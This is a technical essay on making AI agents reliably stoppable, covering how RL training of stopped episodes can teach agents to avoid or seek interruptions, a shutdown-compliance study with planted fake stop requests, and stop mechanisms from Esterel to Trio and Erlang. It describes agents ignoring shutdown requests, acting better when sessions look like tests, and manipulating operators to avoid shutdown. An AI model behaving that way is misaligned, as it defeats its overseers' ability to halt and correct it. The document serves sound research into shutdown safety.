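Training methods that ignore interruptions may also ignore problems the agent should learn to avoid. In another test, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Agents trained with the methods that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those trained with the methods that disabled the switch avoided it. A similar problem might arise for a mailbox agent if the mail server dropped half of its bulk deletions. The developer would want the agent to learn to delete messages another way, but not to learn to work around STOP. The training code therefore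 has to distinguish failures that are part of the task from interruptions.

A language model is very different from these small tables. Arbital, a site that explains AI alignment, objected that the 2016 paper doesn't solve the general problem of an AI that tries to prevent its own switch-off, contrary to some media coverage. I think that is right, and it matters more for language models than for warehouse robots. The theorems limit what an agent learns from its interruptions, but a language model has already been trained on text about off switches. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and developers mostly use methods of that kind to train language models with RL.

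### The same routes under policy gradient

Policy gradient methods adjust the model's probabilities directly. After each episode, training makes the agent's choices more or less likely in proportion to the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward.

Let p be the probability that the agent takes route A, and b the baseline. Suppose the developer masks stopped episodes, so that training skips them when it updates the model. If the only thing to learn is the log-odds of taking A, the average push on that number is:

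```
push = p(1 − p) · [ ½(10 − b) − (8 − b) ]
     = p(1 − p) · ( b/2 − 3 )
```

The ½ is there because only half of the A episodes survive. The push favours A if b is above 6 and B if it is below, so everything depends on how the developer computes the baseline. Here are the options, leaving out the factor p(1 − p), which is never negative:

| Stopped episodes | Baseline | Push towards A | What the agent learns |
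|---|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | Any | −3 | B |
| Masked | None (b = 0) | −3 | B |
| Masked | Average of surviving episodes (8 to 10) | +1 to +2 | A |
| Masked | Average including the zeros (8 − 3p) | 1 − 1.5p | A two-thirds of the time |

Masking interrupted episodes without a baseline has no effect, because an episode with zero reward wouldn't have changed the model anyway. If the baseline includes the zeros, the push vanishes at p = 2/3, and the agent moves towards A below that value and towards B above it. A developer could reasonably describe each of the last three options as "we mask interrupted episodes", yet they produce three different agents with the same scaffold.

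The developer could also count every surviving A episode twice, to make up for the half that the owner stopped. The push is then +2, whatever the baseline is. But this requires knowing how likely each stop was.

### When a stop means that something went wrong

The stops considered so far have been unrelated to the agent's work. In practice, an owner often presses Stop because the agent is making a mistake, and masking then hides the mistake.

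Suppose a risky route C is equally likely to go well and earn 12 or go badly and earn 0. It averages 6, so the agent should prefer B. The owner stops every episode that is going badly early on. If training averages only the remaining episodes, C appears to earn 12. The agent learns to choose C, and the owner then has to stop half of its jobs. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post, gives a similar example in which deleting the interrupted episodes makes the worse action look better. It adds that reweighting the remaining episodes still has problems.

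The agent might even learn to seek interruptions. If training uses one baseline for the whole episode, finishing a failed job counts against the agent's choices but being stopped doesn't, so an agent whose job is going badly does better if the owner stops it.

Counting stopped episodes as zero gives the right answer for route C, 6 against 8, but the wrong one for route A. No fixed masking rule handles both, because the training code receives only a bare STOP, without the owner's reason for pressing it. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by assuming that the reward function is already correct and that interruptions carry no information about the task.

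A better option for the mailbox agent is to finish the stopped episode on a copy of the mailbox and use the reward earned there. Route A then earns 10 and route C earns 0. Leike and colleagues list continuing the episode in simulation among the proposed solutions. This should be easy when training already runs in a sandbox and hard when the agent trains on live services.

*Parenting* (2019) proposes learning from a person's preferences between short clips of the agent's behaviour. The agent then loses no reward when an episode ends early, and the person would never favour a clip in which the agent avoids an interruption. The second claim is plausible in a small grid world, where such a clip is easy to recognise. In a mailbox, the person could miss it, because a clip of the agent tidying the archive looks harmless even if the tidying helps the agent avoid an interruption.

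### Cut-off episodes in language-model training

Published training recipes for language models rarely cover an operator's stop order, but they have to handle rollouts (training attempts) that end early for other reasons, most commonly a length limit.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced overlong filtering, which leaves rollouts that hit the length limit out of the update. According to the *DAPO* page in the manual for Swift, a training framework, this is done because a forced cut-off makes the reward noisy, so the model can't distinguish poor quality from excessive length. But some of the excluded rollouts contain useful evidence. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) describes weaker models that give the correct answer and then keep generating text until they reach the limit.

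The *GRPO Trainer* documentation for TRL, a widely used training library, recommends masking for stability, though the option is off by default. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good rollouts hit the length limit, so masking discarded most of the data and the reward stopped improving. The remedy was to raise the limit.

GRPO, the method this trainer implements, runs each task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it matters whether a masked rollout still counts towards that average. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained research agents and masked the 10–15% of rollouts that exceeded the limit on turns or tokens, but kept them in the group's average. If rollouts stopped by an operator were treated the same way and given a reward of zero, the agent in the two-route example would end up choosing route A two-thirds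 of the time.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, compared the choices directly. They used PPO, a policy gradient method in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward and provides the baseline. They proved that if training filters cut-off rollouts from both networks, and the critic is accurate, the model maximises:

```
E[ R | s, C ]     the expected reward on task s, given that the rollout finishes
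```

This is the general form of the baseline that averages only surviving episodes. It does not directly discourage the model from running into the limit. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model this way on coding problems, the reward of finished rollouts rose, but the share of cut-off rollouts approached 100%. Joint filtering also led to more cut-offs on maths problems.

To fix this, they kept the cut-off rollouts in the critic's data and filtered them only from the model's own updates. This restores some pressure to finish, and it gave the best overall reward of the three filtering strategies they compared. Developers want that pressure when the cut-off is a length limit, but using the same method on episodes stopped by an operator would train in a mild preference for not being interrupted. This last point is an inference, since none of the experiments involved an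 operator's stop. But they show that the way training handles cut-off rollouts can strongly affect how a real language model responds to cut-offs.

Some recipes for training agents discard rollouts that end early for other reasons. *AgentOmnia* (2026) discards rollouts spoiled by outside faults, including unexpected shutdowns. Of the rollouts that exceed the length limit, it discards some and gives the rest a negative reward. *PyVision-RL* (2026) removes rollouts in which interaction between the agent and environment has broken down. *Let It Flow* (2025) discards rollouts with unreliable rewards and starts new ones from the same point. In the two-route example, replacing discarded rollouts would keep the batch full, but the agent would still learn route B without a baseline and route A with a baseline that averages the surviving rollouts.

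In such a pipeline, the effect of an operator's stop probably depends on how the training code classifies it. If the code treats the stop as an unexpected shutdown, it discards the rollout. If it registers only a missing answer, it counts the rollout as a failure, which gives the agent an incentive to prefer route B. A synchronous scaffold can help because it registers exactly when STOP occurs. It can record "stopped by the owner", "reached the limit" and "crashed" as different endings, so developers can choose how training treats each one.

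### Asking a model to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how current models respond when asked to stop. The researchers inserted a shutdown request into recorded agent sessions and logged the model's next response. They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten positions in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check the request's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and continuing the task all counted as non-compliance.

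The overall rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two benchmarks of software tasks, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses there, the model agreed to stop but chose "postpone", so some of these failures may be less serious than they sound.

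Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature system, and planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the model read during a task. With a planted request, stopping is the mistake. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature checks | Non-compliance without | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
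| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, Fable 5 was hard to fool but ignored many genuine requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both genuine and fake ones. These errors are understandable because unsigned text gives a model little basis for telling an owner from an attacker. The runs without signatures also left out the named operator and the reminder to verify, so the signature check may not explain all of the difference from the signed runs.

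All of these tests measure how a model responds to a request to stop, but a strong abort doesn't depend on the model's response. If premises 1 to 5 hold, the scaffold orders no further effects after STOP, whether the model is Qwen (47.5%) or Fable (0.0%). A request planted in a file can't set the STOP signal, because the program receives the file's text only as the value of a tool result. Even the lowest rates in the table are no substitute for a strong abort, since an owner who presses Stop wants it to work every time.

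The rates are less informative about what a model might do before STOP. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant. Their tests also cover only goals given in the model's instructions, not goals it might have acquired in training. The benchmark sessions were also easy to recognise as tests. Two other models, acting as judges, gave them an average score of about 0.95 or higher for being an evaluation, compared with 0.79 for the developer conversations. A model that behaves better when a session looks like a test would appear safer on the benchmarks than it is.

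### Frozen weights, memory and context

Most owners never train the model behind their agent, so pressing Stop doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) illustrates this with a small simulated agent that learned its task before anyone interrupted it. Without interruptions, it earned a total reward of 9,967. When a person then pressed the button 50 times, the total fell to 5,655, but the agent never disabled the button because it had never lost reward to an interruption during training. Orseau and Armstrong also note that a developer can train an agent first and add interruptions to the finished policy, and they regard continual learning as the hard case.

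While a model's weights are frozen, training can't teach it to avoid the owner's stops, but the next training run could. If a provider trains a new version on logs from real sessions and scores stopped sessions as failures, the sessions the owner stopped receive zero reward, as in route A.

An agent can also adapt without any change to its weights, because the scaffold puts earlier events into the next request. Suppose the mailbox agent keeps notes between jobs:

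| Job | Place | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inbox | Finished, owner pleased |
| 2 | Inbox | Owner stopped the job |
| 3 | Archive | Finished, owner fairly pleased |
| 4 | Inbox | Owner stopped the job |

A capable model that reads these notes before job 5 may well start with the archive. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* found that, before RL, models switched to another action after a failure about as often as an ideal Bayesian player would. RL then made them more decisive, so they switched more often when switching helped and less often when it didn't. The experiments didn't test stop buttons, but a model that counts an interruption as a failure could learn route B from four lines of text.

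The same thing can happen within a single job. After a pause, the model's context may include the interruption, and the model can plan the remaining work around it. An abort that starts a new job with an empty history removes this influence, but it also removes everything else the agent had gathered about the mailbox.

The scaffold controls what goes into the notes, so a developer could leave the stops out, but that would hide mistakes, as masking does on route C. An owner who stopped the agent from deleting job offers, for example, wants it to remember. It seems better to ask the owner for a reason after each stop and keep only what concerns the task. The notes would then include "Don't delete messages from recruiters" but not "the owner needed the inbox at ten past two".

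## Whether a synchronous language is needed

The scaffold's part of the argument comes down to one rule, that no effect starts after STOP. A few lines of Python can enforce it:

```
def order(effect):
    with lock:
        if stopped:
            return "refused"
        start(effect)        # launches the tool without waiting for it

def stop():
    global stopped
    with lock:
        stopped = True
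```

The lock lets only one of the two functions run at a time. If `stop` acquires the lock first, `order` refuses every later call. As long as all effects go through `order` and nothing resets `stopped`, this code has the same stop property as the strong abort. Khan's external gate applies the same idea in a separate process.

So a developer can build a reliable stop without Esterel. But the flag only blocks new effects, while the model call, the subagents and any running tools continue. To end those too, or to stop one subagent without stopping the others, the developer needs a way to end code that is already running.

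### Cancel scopes

In structured concurrency, no task can outlive the block of code that started it. Trio, a Python library, enforces this with nurseries, which are blocks that don't end until all the tasks inside them have ended. A cancel scope around a nursery can end the whole group:

```
with trio.CancelScope() as job:        # STOP calls job.cancel()
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
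        nursery.start_soon(tidy, "Inbox")
        nursery.start_soon(tidy, "Archive")
```

Scopes nest much as aborts do, and cancelling an outer scope ends everything inside it. Each task inside gets an exception at its next checkpoint, which is any call to one of the library's own asynchronous operations. Every later call in the scope also raises an exception, so a task that catches the first one can't use such a call to send a last message. In Python's standard asyncio library, the task gets the exception only once, so it could still send the message.

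Ordinary functions contain no checkpoints, so if the delete tool uses a blocking mail library to work through 400 messages, a cancellation won't take effect until the tool has finished. A programmer can also shield a block from outside cancellation, and a shield around an effect would prevent STOP from interrupting that effect.

Trio guarantees that a cancelled operation did not happen, but only for single operations. Deleting a message takes two operations: sending the request and waiting for the answer. If the cancellation arrives during the wait, the program stops waiting, but the server still deletes the message.

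A nursery waits for its tasks, so the caller learns of the stop only when all of them have ended. Clause B4 forbids effects after the caller observes the stop, so the nursery satisfies it even if a tool keeps running after cancellation and deletes fifty more messages before then. This would not satisfy the owner, who counts deletions from the moment they press the button.

Swift and Kotlin also have structured concurrency with cooperative cancellation. Khan points out that such designs deal only with cancellation, so they don't hold effects for approval or prevent repeats.

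### Killing a thread from outside

Java's `Thread.stop` used to stop another thread without that thread's cooperation. It raised an exception at almost any point in the thread's work, and the thread released its locks as the exception spread. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains why this was unsafe. Suppose a tool moves a message to the trash by taking it off one list and adding it to another. If the stop comes between the two steps, the message is on neither list, and other threads can use the damaged lists because the lock has been released. The resulting errors might not appear for days. Catching the exception and repairing the damage isn't practical, because a second stop could interrupt the repair.

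According to OpenJDK's *Release Note*, Java deprecated `Thread.stop` in 1998 and removed it in version 26. The recommended replacement is a variable that the thread checks regularly, which brings back the scattered checks that Esterel's abort avoids.

Haskell kept forced interruption, letting one thread raise an exception in another at any point (Marlow, Peyton Jones and colleagues, *Asynchronous Exceptions in Haskell*, 2001). Purely functional code changes no shared data, so a program can safely abandon a calculation halfway. Code that does change shared data can postpone exceptions during a critical section. A thread waiting for a lock in such a section could then be impossible to stop, so threads can still receive exceptions while waiting in operations that may block indefinitely.

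That special case causes trouble in clean-up code. *What you need to know about bracket* (2014) describes a program that deletes its temporary files one by one. Although the code has postponed exceptions, one still interrupts the deletions partway, and the remaining files stay on the disk.

Esterel avoids damaged data inside the program because an abort never interrupts a reaction partway through. The block either runs to its next `pause` or doesn't run at all in that instant, so its data are in the state that the last complete reaction left. The drawback is that reactions must be short. Tools that run as external tasks lack this protection, and killing one can leave a mailbox half tidied.

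### Supervisors, statecharts and reactors

Erlang programs consist of processes that share no memory, so killing one can't damage another's data. A supervisor is a process that starts other processes and restarts them if they crash. To shut down a process, the supervisor typically asks it to exit, waits a few seconds, and then sends a kill signal that the process can't catch, which makes this a stronger way to end computation than a cancel scope.

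But supervisors exist mainly to keep workers running. If STOP killed a worker directly, its supervisor might restart it, and the new worker could send the same email again, so STOP has to go to the supervisor. Khan describes supervision trees as a solution to crashes inside one trusted runtime, which is a different problem from holding an effect until somebody approves it.

Statecharts, which David Harel introduced in the 1980s, extend state machines with nested states and parallel regions. A single STOP arrow from the outermost state replaces the separate STOP arrows that a flat diagram would need from each state. Statecharts are probably the closest alternative to Esterel, and most popular languages have libraries for them.

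The versions differ in which arrow takes priority. The outer one does in Harel's STATEMATE tool, while the inner one does in UML and in SCXML, a web standard for statecharts. Under the inner-first rule, if a developer adds a reaction to STOP inside the approval state to close the dialog, that arrow can override the one that ends the job. An outer strong abort in Esterel can't be overridden this way.

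Lingua Franca, the deterministic framework behind the driving coach, accepts reactions written in Python or TypeScript. A reactor can have modes such as Running and Stopped. It changes mode only after the reactions at the current logical time have finished, so the change behaves like a weak abort. An effect due at that time would still occur unless the output had its own guard.

### The four clauses compared

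In the table below, cells marked M are based on a measurement, and cells marked R are based on reading the semantics or documentation. Every "yes" assumes that all effects pass through the mechanism, and does not cover requests that have already been sent.

| Approach | B1: hold until decided | B2: rejection holds | B3: no repeats | B4: no effect after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel scopes | Not covered (R) | Not covered (R) | Not covered (R) | Async tools: yes (M, on asyncio). Blocking tools: yes, but the report comes late (R) |
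| Haskell's exceptions | Not covered (R) | Not covered (R) | Not covered (R) | Only if the caller waits and clean-up code has no effects (R) |
| Erlang supervisors | Not covered (R) | Not covered (R) | No, restarts can repeat effects (R) | Yes, if STOP goes through the supervisor (R) |
| Statecharts | If programmed (R) | If programmed (R) | Needs a log (R) | Yes, unless an inner state overrides STOP (R) |
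| Lingua Franca | If programmed (R) | If programmed (R) | Needs a log (R) | After the current logical time, or at once with a guard (R) |
| Synchronous scaffold | If programmed (R) | If programmed (R) | Needs a log (R) | Yes, from the instant of STOP (R) |
| Khan's gate | Yes (M) | Yes (M) | Yes (M) | Yes, except for effects already released (M) |

The synchronous language contributes only to B4. The mailbox scaffold meets B1 and B2 because its output stage waits for a decision, and a programmer could write that stage in any language. B3 needs a record that survives a crash. Esterel doesn't keep such a record, but Temporal does.

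The gate has by far the best evidence. Nobody has yet tested a synchronous scaffold with a real agent, so its row in the table is based only on reasoning.

### What the language adds

The case for a synchronous language rests on agents needing more than one kind of stop. Suppose the owner can stop the job, skip a folder or pause everything, and the scaffold also stops at an hourly cap or when the phone loses its connection. Any of these five events can coincide, so there are 32 combinations. With flags in Python, the developer has to work out the right response to each combination and check the flags in the right order everywhere. In Esterel, the nesting of the blocks determines the response, and a new subagent inside the outer abort block needs no extra code.

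Even a small gate is easy to get wrong. Khan found two bugs in one. If the agent resubmitted an effect that was already waiting for approval, this time with the approval requirement switched off, the gate released the effect but kept the old entry, so a later approval released it again. The other bug let the gate record a rejection of an effect it had already released.

Esterel wouldn't have prevented either mistake, since both are logic errors. But a developer who writes the gate in Lustre can run a model checker on the source, without the separate models that Khan needed.

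### What the language costs

Few programmers know a synchronous language, and the tools are mostly academic, old or commercial. Five of the six frameworks in Khan's tests run on Python, but HipHop.js needs JavaScript, so a Python team would have to compile the synchronous part to C and call it from Python. Khan's wrapper is only 42 lines even in JavaScript, and each integration needed only about 17 to 33 framework-specific lines. In a real codebase, finding every tool that has effects takes more work than writing this code, whichever approach is used.

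Programmers also have to get used to a compiler that rejects sensible-looking code. *SCEst*, by Rathlev, Smyth and colleagues, gives an example based on railway control software. A request becomes pending, and if the resource is free, the program grants the request and clears the pending mark in the same tick. Esterel doesn't allow this because a signal can't be present and then absent within one tick. The programmer can add a second signal or spread the reaction over two ticks, but spreading it means the environment can deliver inputs only every other tick.

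The language SCEst relaxes the rule. Its compiler lets a program read a signal and then change it, as long as the program's sequence determines that order. The results are still deterministic, and the code looks more like ordinary code.

For a stop mechanism, though, the strict rule has its uses. Consider the misplaced guard that Esterel rejects:

```
present ASK else emit M3 end;
emit ASK
```

This program is valid under SCEst's rules. The test finds ASK absent, so the program sends the third message and then asks the owner whether it may continue. The result is deterministic, but it is what the owner wanted to avoid.

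### Who should run the loop

A related dispute is over how much of an agent's workflow belongs in code. *LLM-as-Code*, which favours putting control flow in code, gives the example of an agent summarising eight web pages. A `for` loop would go through them reliably, but a model controlling the loop may fetch one page twice, skip another or finish early. Small error rates also add up over long jobs.

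*LLM-as-Code* reports a success rate of 86.8% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, with a program that calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 and takes at most 15 steps. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two agents may differ in more than whether code or the model controls the loop, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving control into code.

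The argument for letting the model run the loop is that a program contains only the steps its author foresaw. If an invitation refers to an attachment, and the attachment mentions a clash with a flight, a capable model can decide to look up the flight. *LLM-as-Code* concedes that open-ended research may go better if the model runs the loop.

*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) compared the two approaches on 208 simulated business scenarios at SAP. One system planned a graph of steps in advance and revised it when necessary, while the other let the model choose each step as it went. The planned graph generally called fewer unnecessary agents. In several conditions with 200 agents to choose from, the model-led loop found more of the right ones and gave more complete answers. The completeness score didn't penalise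 false or irrelevant additions, so it may have favoured whichever system wrote more.

Both systems could drop a task for a more urgent one, but only at fixed points. The model-led loop checked for urgent tasks after an agent call returned, and the planned graph checked before replanning. This shortened the wait for urgent tasks by 14 to 75%, but a call already under way still had to finish.

A stop mechanism doesn't require settling this dispute. In the mailbox scaffold, the model picks every message and could plan the whole job, but the strong abort still ends the job. Only the parts that admit effects and respond to STOP have to be in code.

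### A stop that has to travel

Interrupting an agent is harder when it runs on several machines. Within one synchronous program, a STOP signal reaches every branch in the same instant. Messages between machines take time, so two machines can share an instant only if they wait for each other.

Engineers handle this with globally asynchronous, locally synchronous designs, an idea from chip-making. Each machine runs its own synchronous program at its own pace, and a message from another machine becomes an input in some later instant. Programs lose the ability to react to the absence of a signal from another machine. If STOP is absent on a remote machine, the owner may not have pressed the button, or the signal may still be on its way. The stop formula therefore holds on each machine only from the instant STOP arrives there.

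Suppose three subagents run on remote machines. Messages take 20 milliseconds to reach one and 400 to reach another, and the third has lost its connection. This is how long after the press each machine could still order an effect:

| Method | 20 ms away | 400 ms away | Disconnected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send STOP to every machine | 20 ms | 400 ms | No limit | None per effect |
| Ask a central gate before each effect | 20 ms | 400 ms | Can't order any | A round trip per effect |
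| Five-second leases | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s | Regular renewals |
| STOP and leases together | 20 ms | 400 ms | 5 s | Regular renewals |

The central gate stops connected machines no faster than a broadcast does, because a release sent just before STOP is still travelling. Its advantage is that a disconnected machine can't get a release at all. Leases, the time-limited permissions that Airlock also uses, limit the delay on disconnected machines without a round trip for each effect, provided that the machines' clocks run at about the same speed. STOP combined with leases seems the best compromise for most agents, but a payment justifies the gate's extra round trip.

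A failed central gate blocks all effects until it is back, so Khan also built a version with three copies that keeps working if one fails. When Khan killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an effect that the old leader had released. With a simulated round trip of 10 milliseconds, a typical admission took 21.5 milliseconds, or about two round trips. The test covered a single failover with all three copies on one computer, and the proofs about the gate don't cover the code that keeps the copies in agreement.

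Lingua Franca can make several machines process STOP at the same logical time. But each machine has to either wait until it knows that no earlier message is still coming or assume a maximum delay. Whichever method the scaffold uses, it should report "stopped" only after every machine has confirmed. Until then, it should report a partial stop, such as "stopped on two of three machines".

### A small synchronous kernel

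A mixed design would use the synchronous language only where its guarantees matter:

| Part | Written in | Role when STOP arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Stop controls, approvals and orders for effects | Lustre or Esterel | A strong abort prevents any further order |
| Prompts, model calls and planning | Python | A cancel scope ends the work |
| Record of released effects | A database | It stays, so that a later run can't repeat them |
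| Tools | Any language, in confined processes | The kernel's task handlers kill them or refuse the final commit |

The kernel runs in its own process and is the only part with the password to the mail account. The Python code sends it proposals. If a Python thread survives its cancel scope, it can keep proposing deletions, but the kernel rejects them. STOP goes to the kernel and the cancel scope separately, so a bug in the Python code can waste money on model calls but can't delete a message. If there are several machines, each has its own kernel and lease.

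The kernel would be small enough to model-check, and the rest of the team wouldn't need to learn Esterel. The drawback is the extra code needed to turn proposals into signals, where a mistake could attach an approval to the wrong message.

For an agent with a single stop button and yes-or-no approvals, Khan's gate is the better choice today because it already exists and needs no new language. A synchronous kernel becomes worthwhile when several kinds of stop, pause and limit overlap. A team can start with the gate and switch later. The wrappers send the gate a few simple commands, mainly to submit an effect, record a decision and cancel a run, and a synchronous kernel could accept the same commands without changes to the tools.
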